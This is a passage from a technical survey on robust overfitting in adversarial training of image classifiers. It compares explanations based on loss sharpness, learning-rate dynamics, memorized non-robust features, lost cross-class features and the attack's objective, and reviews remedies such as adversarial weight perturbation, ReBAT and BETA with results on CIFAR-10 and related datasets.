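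The relative measure still depends on how confident the network is. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the correct class scores 2 below the other class, and a change in the weights widens the gap to 3. The cross-entropy loss rises from 2.1 to 3.0. If the network's scores were all twice as large, it would predict the same classes, but the loss would rise from 4.0 to 6.0. A network's loss can therefore seem flatter just because the network is less confident.

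### How closely flatness follows robustness

Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, using many variants of adversarial training that differed in objective, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, activation function and strength of regularization. Across these networks, robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness but only 0.54 with worst-case sharpness. A straight-line fit therefore accounts for 72% of the variation in robust loss when it uses average-case sharpness, and 29% when it uses worst-case sharpness.

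The table shows some of their results. The first three columns give robust errors in percent, and the last two give rises in loss at the final checkpoint. They measured test error with AutoAttack. Adversarial weight perturbation, explained below, and Entropy-SGD, an optimizer that favours wide minima of the loss, are both designed to increase flatness directly.

| Method | Best test error | Final test error | Final training error | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
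|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 54.6 | 62.8 | 10.7 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 54.0 | 61.2 | 8.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Weight averaging | 53.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Entropy-SGD | 56.9 | 58.6 | 46.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 53.4 | 56.7 | 15.8 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 53.6 | 54.3 | 43.1 | 0.35 | 2.68 |

These errors come from 1,000 test images, so each has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. A one-point difference between methods could be chance, but the eight-point gap for PGD training is too large to explain that way.

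Sharpness is more closely related to robust loss than to robust error, and making a network less confident can reduce the loss without correcting many mistakes. An overfitted network's robust test loss can reach about 4, compared with 2.3 for assigning equal probability to each of ten classes. Label smoothing almost halved average-case sharpness but lowered the final error by only 1.6 points.

When sharpness increases is more informative than how it compares between methods. During PGD training, both kinds of sharpness began to rise when robust overfitting began, after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 60. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with the 200-epoch schedule, where the loss around the weights stayed flat until the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, and then became steadily sharper. They also found it with other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with ℓ2 attacks, and with cyclic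 and cosine schedules. Early stopping therefore also selects weights around which the loss is flatter than it is at the end of training.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

If sharpness causes robust overfitting, training that penalizes it should help. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues introduced, starts from the average robust loss on the training images, ρ(w), and adds the rise ρ(w + v) − ρ(w) that a change v in the weights would cause. The two ρ(w) terms cancel, which leaves

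$$\min_{w}\; \max_{v}\; \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \text{ for each layer } l$$

The attacker now changes both the images and the weights. It chooses a separate change for each image but only one v for the whole batch. One training step has four parts:

1. Attack the batch with ten-step PGD at the current weights.
2. Move each layer's weights uphill on the attacked batch, by a fraction γ of their size.
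3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the same attacked images at the moved weights.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step with that gradient.

Suppose a layer has a single weight of 1.00, with a gradient of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.01. Ordinary training moves the weight to 0.98. AWP first moves it up to 1.01, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weight of 1.00. If the curvature is 30, the gradient at 1.01 is 0.5 and the weight ends at 0.95. If the curvature is 1, the gradient is 0.21 and the weight ends at 0.979, close to the result of ordinary training. AWP changes the update most where the loss is sharply curved, which makes it hard for the weights to settle in a narrow minimum.

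Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds one gradient computation per batch to the eleven that ten-step adversarial training already requires. Wu and colleagues measured an increase in training time of about 8%.

They tested AWP on a pre-activation ResNet-18 with the same schedule and radii as Rice and colleagues. The table gives robust test errors, in percent, under 20-step PGD.

| Dataset and norm | PGD training, best / final | With AWP, best / final |
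|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 46.6 / 55.5 | 40.9 / 44.1 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 33.1 / 35.0 | 27.4 / 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 47.2 / 55.6 | 44.6 / 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 30.9 / 34.1 | 27.3 / 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 72.8 / 79.2 | 69.3 / 69.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 58.7 / 64.7 | 54.4 / 55.3 |

AWP lowered both the best and final errors in every case, by more than the variation between repeated runs. The gap between them almost disappeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. (The CIFAR-10 gap for the ℓ∞ attack is approximate, because the best error with AWP is for γ = 0.005 and the final error is for γ = 0.01.) However, AWP did not prevent robust overfitting on SVHN with the ℓ2 attack, where the gap grew from 1.8 points to 4.8 because the best checkpoint improved more than the final one.

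Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) improved robust error at the best checkpoint, whereas weight penalties, cutout and mixup had added almost nothing to early stopping. The improvement is smaller under AutoAttack. On that test, for a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, AWP lowered the best checkpoint's robust error from 47.4% to 46.0% with PGD training and from 46.9% to 43.8% with TRADES.

### Averaging and interpolating weights

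Averaging the weights from many points in training is a gentler way to look for flat regions. The program trains the network as usual and keeps a separate copy, w̄, which it updates but does not train:

$$\bar w \leftarrow \tau\,\bar w + (1-\tau)\,w$$

If training moves back and forth between the walls of a valley in the loss, the average of the weights lies closer to the middle. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging with soft labels from trained teachers. The released code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting* (2021), loads one teacher trained adversarially and another trained on unaltered images. The student is trained on the original label and both teachers' predictions, and weight averaging starts at the first learning-rate cut.

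Weight averaging alone does not prevent robust overfitting. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, the best checkpoint from averaging performed well, with an error of 53.0%, but the error then rose by seven percentage points, and the loss around the final weights was no flatter than after PGD training. Wang and colleagues' averaged networks also overfitted after a large learning-rate cut.

A likely reason is that the average soon consists entirely of overfitted weights. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, an epoch has 391 updates. If the decay rate τ is 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 updates, or about two and a half epochs, so by epoch 150 it contains almost nothing from epoch 100. Dong, Liu and Shang warn that the benefit may depend strongly on τ and the starting epoch. They also note that Chen and colleagues considered both averaging and the teacher trained on unaltered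 images essential, whereas their own tuned soft labels nearly eliminated the drop without either. The soft labels may therefore account for most of the combined method's benefit. But Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that averaging lets image augmentation raise robust accuracy significantly.

Parameter interpolation goes one step further and continues training from the averaged weights. In the version by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, the program mixes the weights at the end of epoch n with those from which the epoch started:

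$$w'_n = \lambda_n\,w'_{n-1} + (1-\lambda_n)\,w_n, \qquad \lambda_n = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

Each epoch starts at w′ₙ₋₁, so the rule keeps a fraction 9/(n + 10) of the distance the weights moved during the epoch. That is 82% after the first epoch, 45% after the tenth and 7% after the 120th. The network still trains at the full learning rate within each epoch, but its starting weights change more and more slowly from one epoch to the next.

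Liu, Yang and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 together with a second change, a penalty on differences between the network's scaled output scores for the clean and the attacked image. These are the robust errors under AutoAttack, in percent:

| Dataset | PGD training, best / final | Interpolation and score penalty, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7 / 58.6 | 51.2 / 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2 / 80.5 | 73.9 / 74.9 |
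| SVHN | 57.0 / 61.3 | 48.7 / 50.2 |

The gap between the best and final checkpoints fell from 4–5 points to about one. But the benefit of interpolation varies widely. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, interpolation alone raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.6 points over PGD training, and adding the score penalty raised it by another 5.5. On CIFAR-100, interpolation alone added 5.5 points.

They attribute the benefit to slower changes in the decision boundary rather than to flatness. Their theorem shows that when λ is close to 1, the interpolated network's predictions stay close to those of the previous epoch. This limits the damage one epoch can do, but it doesn't show that the earlier weights are better, and many small changes in the same harmful direction could still add up.

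### Why a learning-rate cut first helps and then harms

Sharpness may also explain why robust test error drops just after a learning-rate cut and then rises. In gradient descent along one direction, a lower learning rate lets the weights settle where the curvature is higher. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) extends this idea to training with momentum and random batches.

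They treat the weights at each moment as a random draw from a distribution, because a different sequence of batches would have led to slightly different weights. With learning rate η and momentum κ, training is stable in a direction with curvature a only if

$$a < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}$$

With the usual momentum of 0.9, the limit on sharpness is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. The high initial learning rate keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions until the first cut.

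The noise from random batches spreads the weights around the bottom of the valley. If s² is the variance of the weights in this direction and c the variance of the gradient noise, the average cost of this spread is half of

$$a\,s^2 = \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{c}{2-\eta a/(1+\kappa)}$$

Suppose the curvature is 19 and the noise variance is 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the product is 1. Just after the learning rate is cut to 0.01, the curvature and noise have not changed, but the weights move closer to the bottom of the valley and the product falls to 0.053. This fall corresponds to the sudden improvement in robust test error.

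The lower learning rate then lets the weights move into more sharply curved regions, which reduces the training loss further. Xu and Zhang trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual piecewise schedule. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures grew about fourfold and the noise about twofold. In the example, these changes raise the product from 0.053 to 0.125. Much of the benefit from the cut remains, but the trend has reversed. This reversal corresponds to the slow rise in robust test error.

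Most of that increase comes from the noise. If the noise doubled and the curvature stayed at 19, the product would still reach 0.105. Higher curvature has little net effect on the product unless it is close to the stability limit, because the weights spread less in more sharply curved directions. Gradient noise therefore deserves at least as much attention as curvature in this account.

### What the bound contains

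Xu and Zhang connect these quantities to test performance through a PAC-Bayesian bound. Such a bound limits the expected loss of a network drawn at random from a distribution Q over weights. The limit is the training loss plus a penalty that grows as Q moves away from a distribution fixed before training. Their version holds at each step t with a probability chosen in advance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_t}[L_\varepsilon(w)] \le \hat L_\varepsilon(\tilde w_t) + g_t^\top\Delta_t + \tfrac12\Delta_t^\top H_t\Delta_t + \tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H_t\Sigma_t) + \frac{\|\mu_t\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t)}{2\beta\sigma_P^2} - \frac{\ln\det\Sigma_t}{2\beta} + R_t + C$$

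The left side is the expected robust loss on new images, and the first term on the right is the robust training loss at a nearby reference point w̃. The next two terms depend on the gradient g, the Hessian H and the distance Δ between the reference point and the mean weights μ. Σ is the covariance of the weights, and the trace of HΣ is the sum of as² over all directions. The remaining terms penalize large weights and a spread that is wide or, through the logarithm, very narrow. R is the error from treating the loss as quadratic, C collects the constants, σ_P is the spread of the distribution fixed in advance, and β is a number chosen to balance the terms.

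Xu and Zhang estimated the 20 largest curvatures at each epoch and the gradient noise in those directions. They calculated the spread of the weights from their formulas instead of measuring it over repeated training runs. In these directions, the estimated trace term fell after the cut and then rose along with robust test error, while the logarithmic penalty stayed roughly constant between cuts.

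A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so 20 directions account for a tiny part of the full bound. When the variance in one direction shrinks tenfold, the logarithmic penalty rises by ln(10)/(2β), or about 0.005 if β is the square root of the number of training images (50,000). For 20 directions, the total rise is about 0.1. If the variance shrank tenfold in 1% of all directions, the penalty would rise by more than 500, far more than any realistic robust loss. The estimates show which quantities change along with test error, but not that the whole bound falls and rises with it.

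The curvatures are also unscaled Hessian eigenvalues, which depend on the size of the weights. At Xu and Zhang's settings, weight decay alone could shrink the weights by up to about 60% between epochs 100 and 150. This would raise the curvature about sevenfold in layers whose scale doesn't affect the network's output. Gradient updates counteract some of the shrinkage, so the actual effect is probably smaller. Stutz and colleagues' scaled measures also rise during overfitting, so the loss does become sharper, but the fourfold figure may exaggerate the increase.

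In standard training, curvature and noise also grew at a learning rate of 0.01, but unlike in adversarial training, both fell almost to zero after the cut to 0.001. One plausible reason is that a network can fit unaltered images almost perfectly. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, so it falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. In adversarial training, the network rarely becomes this certain on all its training images.

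### Whether flatness is the cause

Flatness might accompany good generalization without causing it. Results from Stutz and colleagues give this objection considerable support, because the flat networks also fit their training images less closely. Across the 19 networks in the full table, average-case sharpness correlates with the best–final gap in robust error at 0.77. Final robust training error correlates more strongly with the gap, at −0.85, and with sharpness at −0.86. Holding training error constant reduces the correlation between sharpness and the gap to about 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few networks.

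When two networks had similar training errors, the flatter one did not always have the smaller gap. Label smoothing and weight averaging ended with training errors of 8% and 10%, and both had gaps of about seven points, although the network with label smoothing was only half as sharp. Training with randomly corrupted labels and training with strong weight decay ended with training errors of 30% and 33%. The network trained with corrupted labels was flatter and had the smaller gap, 0.7 points against 3.3.

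Final sharpness also had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the error at the best checkpoint, so it indicates how much a network has overfitted rather than how robust it could have been. Xu and Zhang, citing a comparison by Kim and colleagues (2023), say that no single measure reliably indicates robust generalization in every setting.

Wu and colleagues argue that a flatter loss reduces the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images, and that it improves robust test accuracy only if robust training accuracy is high enough. Early stopping gave the flattest loss of the methods they compared, but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it ended training when the network resisted attacks on only 60% of its training images.

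Random changes to the weights during training flattened the loss only when the changes were at least 60% of the size of the weights. At 100%, the loss was about as flat as with AWP at γ = 0.005, but robust test accuracy fell because the network could no longer fit its training images. Flattening the loss is therefore not enough by itself to improve robust test accuracy, and AWP's success depends on how it flattens the loss.

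The best evidence that sharpness contributes to robust overfitting is that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) targets sharpness directly and improves the best checkpoint as well as the last. If AWP only slowed the fitting of training images, early stopping should work about as well. But AWP changes every update, so some of its benefit could come from effects other than flatness.

Too much flattening also lowers robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised γ to 0.02, they got their flattest loss and smallest train–test gap, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Xu and Zhang argue that this tradeoff is unavoidable, because a network can reach a low robust training loss only if the curvature is high in at least a few directions. They associate these directions with robust features, which are image patterns that remain useful under attack. AWP also penalizes curvature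 in these directions, and its high training loss suggests that it penalizes too much. Xu and Zhang propose a more selective penalty that would exclude the useful directions.

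## Studies of attack strength and of the features the network learns

Some explanations of robust overfitting concern the patterns that a network learns from attacked images. Wang and colleagues argue that a lower learning rate lets the network memorize misleading patterns that the attack added to the training images. Wei and colleagues find that the network also relies less on helpful patterns that several classes share. Both changes may occur, but most of the evidence comes from measurements taken while robust test error was rising, so it can't establish what caused the rise.

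Another explanation is that the attack used in training maximizes the wrong quantity. A training method that corrects this nearly eliminated the drop in robust accuracy, but no one appears to have independently reproduced that result.

### Robust and non-robust features

A feature is any property of an image that a network can use to predict the image's class. In a photograph of a dog, the shape of the muzzle is a robust feature, because shifting each colour value by at most eight levels barely changes it. The photograph may also contain a texture that is too faint for a person to notice but is more common in pictures of dogs than of cats. This texture is a non-robust feature if an attacker can replace it with one typical of cats.

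Wang and colleagues take their definitions from Ilyas and colleagues (2019). Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let g(x) be the value of a feature in image x. The feature is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose the muzzle and the texture both average 0.5, and an attacker can lower the muzzle by 0.1 and the texture by 0.8. Under attack, the muzzle still averages 0.4, but the texture averages −0.3 and indicates the wrong class.

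Wang and colleagues tested whether attacked images contain non-robust features of the class that the network mistakes them for. They attacked CIFAR-10 training images using an adversarially trained network, kept the ones it misclassified, and relabelled them with the classes it predicted. For example, an attacked image of a dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat". After further training on these images, without new attacks, the network classified more than 55% of unaltered test images correctly. With random labels, its accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

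This evidence is weaker than it looks because the labels were the network's own predictions, so its outputs already matched them before the extra training began. It could keep much of its earlier accuracy without learning anything from the added patterns, whereas random labels forced it to change its predictions. Training a new network on the relabelled images would be a better test.

### Training as a game

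Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game in which the training program changes the weights to lower the loss and the attacker changes the images to raise it. They argue that robust accuracy stays level at a constant learning rate of 0.1 because the two are balanced. Cutting the rate upsets this balance because the network can then fit finer detail, while the attack's radius and number of steps stay the same. Yu and colleagues had similarly suggested that a fixed attack becomes too weak for some training images.

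The harm then comes about in three steps, which are easiest to follow with dogs and cats:

1. Before the cut, the attacker adds a faint cat texture to a training photograph of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat.
2. After the cut, the network learns to classify the attacked photograph as a dog, partly by treating the cat texture as a sign of a dog.
3. At test time, an attacker starts from a photograph of a cat. Strengthening its cat texture now moves the prediction towards "dog".

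The third step makes the attack easier, because an attacker starting from a photograph of a cat can produce a pattern typical of cats more easily than one typical of another class. Dong, Xu and colleagues also attribute robust overfitting to memorization, but they mean memorization of one-hot labels. The game explanation adds a mechanism by which memorizing training images creates new errors on test images.

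The idea that the two players can fail to reach a good outcome has some theoretical precedent. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a linear classifier with robust and non-robust features. They prove that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. This failure to converge is a different problem from overfitting to the training images.

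### Checks on the game explanation

To test the second step, Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and gave them to later checkpoints. These checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly without a learning-rate cut and most of them after one, but the improvement did not carry over to test images. However, the network could have fit the attacked training images by memorizing other details of the photographs, without learning to associate cat texture with dogs.

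They also trained the checkpoint from epoch 100 for ten more epochs on images with added non-robust patterns of up to 4/255. After a learning-rate cut, stronger patterns led to larger falls in robust test accuracy, but the falls were much smaller without a cut. Fitting non-robust patterns at a low learning rate can therefore harm robustness.

However, the experiment doesn't test whether the network learns these patterns with the wrong label. Wang and colleagues chose the patterns to lower the training loss, so the patterns matched the correct labels. This is like adding dog texture to an image of a dog, whereas the proposed mechanism requires cat texture on an image of a dog.

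The remaining checks are measurements on networks that were already overfitting. In one, Wang and colleagues attacked test images at successive checkpoints, kept the successful attacks, and measured the share that caused the network from epoch 60 to make the same mistake. This share fell as overfitting progressed. For example, when the late network called an attacked image of a cat a dog, the early network became less likely to call it a dog too. That fits the third step, in which the attacker no longer needs to add dog texture. But the share would probably have fallen even if that explanation were wrong, because attacks designed for one network tend to work less well on another, and the late network's weights move further from those at epoch 60 as training continues.

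Wang and colleagues also compared training errors with test errors for each pair of classes A and B. They measured the share of attacked training images of A that the network classified as B before the learning-rate cut, and the increase after the cut in the share of attacked test images of B that it classified as A. The correlation between the two across pairs grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. The game explanation predicts this, because training on attacked dogs that look like cats should lead the network to mistake attacked cats for dogs at test time. However, networks tend to confuse similar classes in both directions, so a general increase in errors could produce the same correlation.

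The confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each label to images of each class, helps to rule out the simplest version of that alternative. Suppose that before the cut, the network labels 300 attacked cat images as dogs and 100 attacked dog images as cats. If all errors grew in proportion, the difference between these numbers would grow too. Wang and colleagues found that the matrix instead became more symmetric. They swapped the rows and columns of the matrix, subtracted the result from the original, and measured the size of the difference by its spectral norm, the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. The norm fell from at least 350 before the cut to at most 150 later in training.

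The timing fits poorly with the game explanation, because the matrix became more symmetric almost as soon as the learning rate fell, when robust test accuracy was close to its best and little memorization had taken place. A high learning rate makes the weights fluctuate, which can temporarily bias the network towards some classes. Reducing those fluctuations could make the matrix more symmetric without any memorization.

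Wang and colleagues repeated these three measurements with cosine and linear schedules, which also lead to robust overfitting. Each quantity changed in the same direction as before. These changes therefore don't require an abrupt cut in the learning rate, but the repeats can't distinguish between the explanations, because it still becomes small.

### Restoring the balance

If robust overfitting comes from an imbalance, weakening the network's ability to fit or strengthening the attack should reduce it. The remedy from Wang and colleagues, ReBAT, does the former. It divides the learning rate by 1.5 at each cut on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, instead of by 10, and keeps a running average of the weights, θ̄. It also penalizes the network for disagreeing with the averaged copy on attacked images:

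$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,f_{\bar\theta}(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. A second version, ReBAT++, also raises the attack radius during training from 8/255 to 10/255 after the first cut. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for the best and final checkpoints.

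| Network and dataset | PGD training | ReBAT | ReBAT++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 47.5 / 42.3 | 51.1 / 51.2 | 51.5 / 51.4 |
| 34-layer Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.9 / 45.9 | 54.8 / 54.8 | 54.8 / 54.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.8 / 19.8 | 27.6 / 27.3 | 27.5 / 27.3 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 17.3 / 14.2 | 20.5 / 19.8 | 20.7 / 20.5 |

ReBAT almost eliminated the drop in robust accuracy and improved the best checkpoint by about three points. A later comparison, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), lists 50.7% robust accuracy for both the best and final checkpoints of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with ReBAT. This differs slightly from the original figures, so it probably comes from a new training run that reproduced the result.

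Most of the effect comes from the smaller learning-rate cut. In the runs with weight averaging alone, this cut had already reduced the drop to 0.2 points. Adding the penalty raised final accuracy from 50.6% to 51.2%. The penalty matters more when the cut is large. With the usual tenfold cut, a much stronger penalty reduced the drop from 6.1 points to 1.6.

The ReBAT intervention affects more than non-robust features. At epoch 200, robust accuracy on the training images was 65% with ReBAT and over 80% with PGD training. Like many of the methods that flatten the loss, ReBAT may help simply because the network fits its training images less closely.

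Wang and colleagues also tried strengthening only the attack, keeping the tenfold cut. They trained a ResNet-18 with weight averaging at a radius of 8/255, then raised the radius and the number of attack steps after the cut. The table gives accuracies in percent, with robust accuracy again measured by AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training radius after the cut | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points | Final accuracy on unaltered images |
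|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 49.9 | 43.8 | 6.1 | 84.9 |
| 10/255 | 50.9 | 46.1 | 4.8 | 82.5 |
| 12/255 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 3.3 | 80.3 |
| 14/255 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 1.8 | 76.7 |
| 16/255 | 49.6 | 48.5 | 1.1 | 73.1 |

This experiment is the best evidence that the balance between attack and network matters, because the learning rate followed the same schedule in every run. But the strongest attack lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost 12 points. A stronger attack also makes the training images harder to fit, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of memorizing non-robust features from that of fitting the training images closely in general.

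The size of the drop also depends on the network. With PGD training and the usual learning-rate cuts, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by only 0.7 points for the compact MobileNet-V2, from 46.0% to 45.3%, but by 4.5 points for VGG-16, an older and much larger convolutional network. The game explanation would predict this result if MobileNet-V2 is too small to overpower the attack even at a low learning rate.

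### Cross-class features

Wei and colleagues distinguish cross-class features, which two or more classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, from class-specific features, which belong to only one class, such as a deer's antlers. The researchers consider only features that the network uses on attacked images, so their cross-class features are meant to be robust.

To measure how far the network relies on shared features, they look at its last layer, which computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of features. If h_j(x) is the value of feature j and W_ij is its weight for class i, the feature contributes h_j(x)W_ij to the score. Wei and colleagues list these contributions for every attacked test image of class i, using the score for its own class, and average the lists to get a vector A_i. They compare two classes by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

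$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}$$

Suppose wheels contribute 3 to the scores of both cars and trucks, a rounded roof contributes 4 to cars, and a cargo bed contributes 4 to trucks. The vectors are then (3, 4, 0) for cars and (3, 0, 4) for trucks, and their cosine similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. If the wheels contribute only 1 to each score, the similarity falls to 1/17, or about 0.06.

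Class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of all positive similarities between different classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, so the maximum is 90. Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at a radius of 8/255 and found a CAS of 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the last. Between the best and last checkpoints, the average similarity between two classes fell from about 0.28 to 0.10 as robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%.

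CAS also fell after the best checkpoint on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and with an ℓ2 attack. The fall was negligible at a radius of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild. Wei and colleagues saw the same decline when they compared each image with the most similar image from another class instead of comparing class averages. When they averaged over all pairs of images, however, the similarities were close to zero throughout training, so the result depends on how one measures sharing.

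They attribute the decline to one-hot labels. Wheels help the network distinguish a car from a bird, but they also raise the score for "truck", to which the label assigns zero probability. If an image of a car scores 3 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "bird", and wheels contribute 2 points to each of the first two scores, the cross-entropy loss is 0.35. Without the wheels, it would be 0.55. But however much more the wheels contributed, the loss would not fall below 0.31, because "truck" would stay one point behind "car". To reduce the loss further, the network has to strengthen features that only cars have.

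This example shows why training would eventually stop strengthening shared features, but not why it would weaken them, since removing the wheels still raises the loss. Weight decay might weaken them, or the attack might make the shared features count as evidence against the correct class.

Soft labels should reduce the pressure because they can assign some probability to "truck". Wei and colleagues found that with labels from a teacher network, CAS differed little between the best and last checkpoints. But this experiment changed the labels, and nobody has forced a network to keep its cross-class features while leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The other CAS results are measurements taken while robust error rose.

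CAS alone is also a poor predictor of robustness. The network had a higher CAS at epoch 10 than at the end of training, but lower robust accuracy (36.9% versus 42.5%). Any network that fits one-hot labels closely is likely to use more distinct features for each class, so the fall in CAS could be a side effect of close fitting.

Wei and colleagues also compared heat maps showing which image regions influenced individual decisions. They chose images that only the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack. For one car, the best checkpoint used most of the vehicle, including the wheels, while the last checkpoint used only the roof. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that not every image shows such a clear pattern.

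### Whether the two explanations agree

The two explanations are compatible, because a network could both gain misleading non-robust features and lose useful cross-class ones. Wei and colleagues say that the network memorizes attacked training images while it abandons cross-class features. In both explanations, robust overfitting comes from the pressure to keep reducing the training loss when the robust features can't reduce it much further.

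The two explanations predict different errors. Wheels separate cars and trucks from the other eight classes, so a network that ignores wheels should mistake more cars for ships or birds. Memorized non-robust features should instead add errors between classes that the network already confused in training. Wang and colleagues found a correlation between training and test errors, which favours the second prediction but doesn't show how many of the new errors fall in those pairs of classes. A more direct test would count the new errors for each pair of classes and compare pairs that share many features with pairs that share few.

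### Whether the attack has the wrong objective

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace robust overfitting to the loss that the attack maximizes. Adversarial training aims to reduce classification error, but the error on each image is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses a smooth surrogate, usually the cross-entropy loss. With suitable scaling, this loss is never lower than the classification error, so reducing it also limits the error. But the attack increases the loss, and a higher loss doesn't guarantee a misclassification.

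Their three-class example shows the difference. An image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the network gives the classes scores of −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The image (0, −1) belongs to class 1 and gets scores of 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8.

| Attack | Change to the image | Scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Cross-entropy loss | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
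| Maximize cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 1 (correct) |
| Maximize the lead of a wrong class | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | 3 (wrong) |

The first attack raises the loss more by bringing both wrong classes close to the correct one, but neither overtakes it. The second attack concentrates on one wrong class and causes an error at a lower loss. With only two classes, the loss always increases with the wrong class's lead, so raising the loss and causing an error can't conflict. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 (ln 2) guarantees a correct answer and a loss above 2.30 (ln 10) guarantees an error, so the two objectives can disagree only between these values.

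The method that Robey and colleagues propose, BETA, runs a separate attack for each wrong class j and looks for the change that gives it the largest lead over the correct class y:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

The attack then keeps the change that gives a wrong class the largest lead over the correct one. If that lead is positive, the attack has caused an error. If an exact search finds no positive lead, no permitted change can cause one. Training still minimizes cross-entropy on the attacked image. The attacker and the network now have different objectives, so one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

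When used to test nine published CIFAR-10 networks, BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times faster. Training with BETA takes a lot of compute, because CIFAR-10 requires nine attacks per image instead of one.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and reported these accuracies, in percent, at the best and last checkpoints. APGD is AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD.

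| Training method | 40-step PGD | BETA attack | APGD | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.9 / 39.5 | 43.6 / 40.2 | 44.4 / 42.6 | 83.7 / 83.2 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.8 / 42.9 | 44.3 / 41.0 | 43.3 / 41.3 | 81.6 / 81.4 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.2 / 45.0 | 44.5 / 44.4 | 44.3 / 44.1 | 85.4 / 85.3 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.2 / 48.7 | 46.9 / 45.9 | 45.3 / 45.3 | 82.1 / 81.7 |

With ten steps, BETA's accuracy hardly declined after the best checkpoint, but the size of its advantage over PGD training at the last checkpoint is uncertain. The PGD-trained network scored higher under APGD than under 40-step PGD, so APGD missed errors that PGD found. That network's accuracy fell by less than two points after its best checkpoint under APGD, but by more than six under 40-step PGD.

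These results come from changing the attack's objective, but they don't show that the usual objective causes robust overfitting. Adversarial weight perturbation, tuned soft labels and ReBAT all nearly eliminate the drop on CIFAR-10 while still using a cross-entropy attack. The theoretical argument also concerns attacks that are too weak, which would leave a network vulnerable on training and test images alike. It doesn't explain why robust error would rise on test images while falling on training images. Running BETA on the training images of an overfitted network trained with PGD would help test the explanation. If the network also resisted BETA on those images, a weak training attack could hardly explain its failures on test images.

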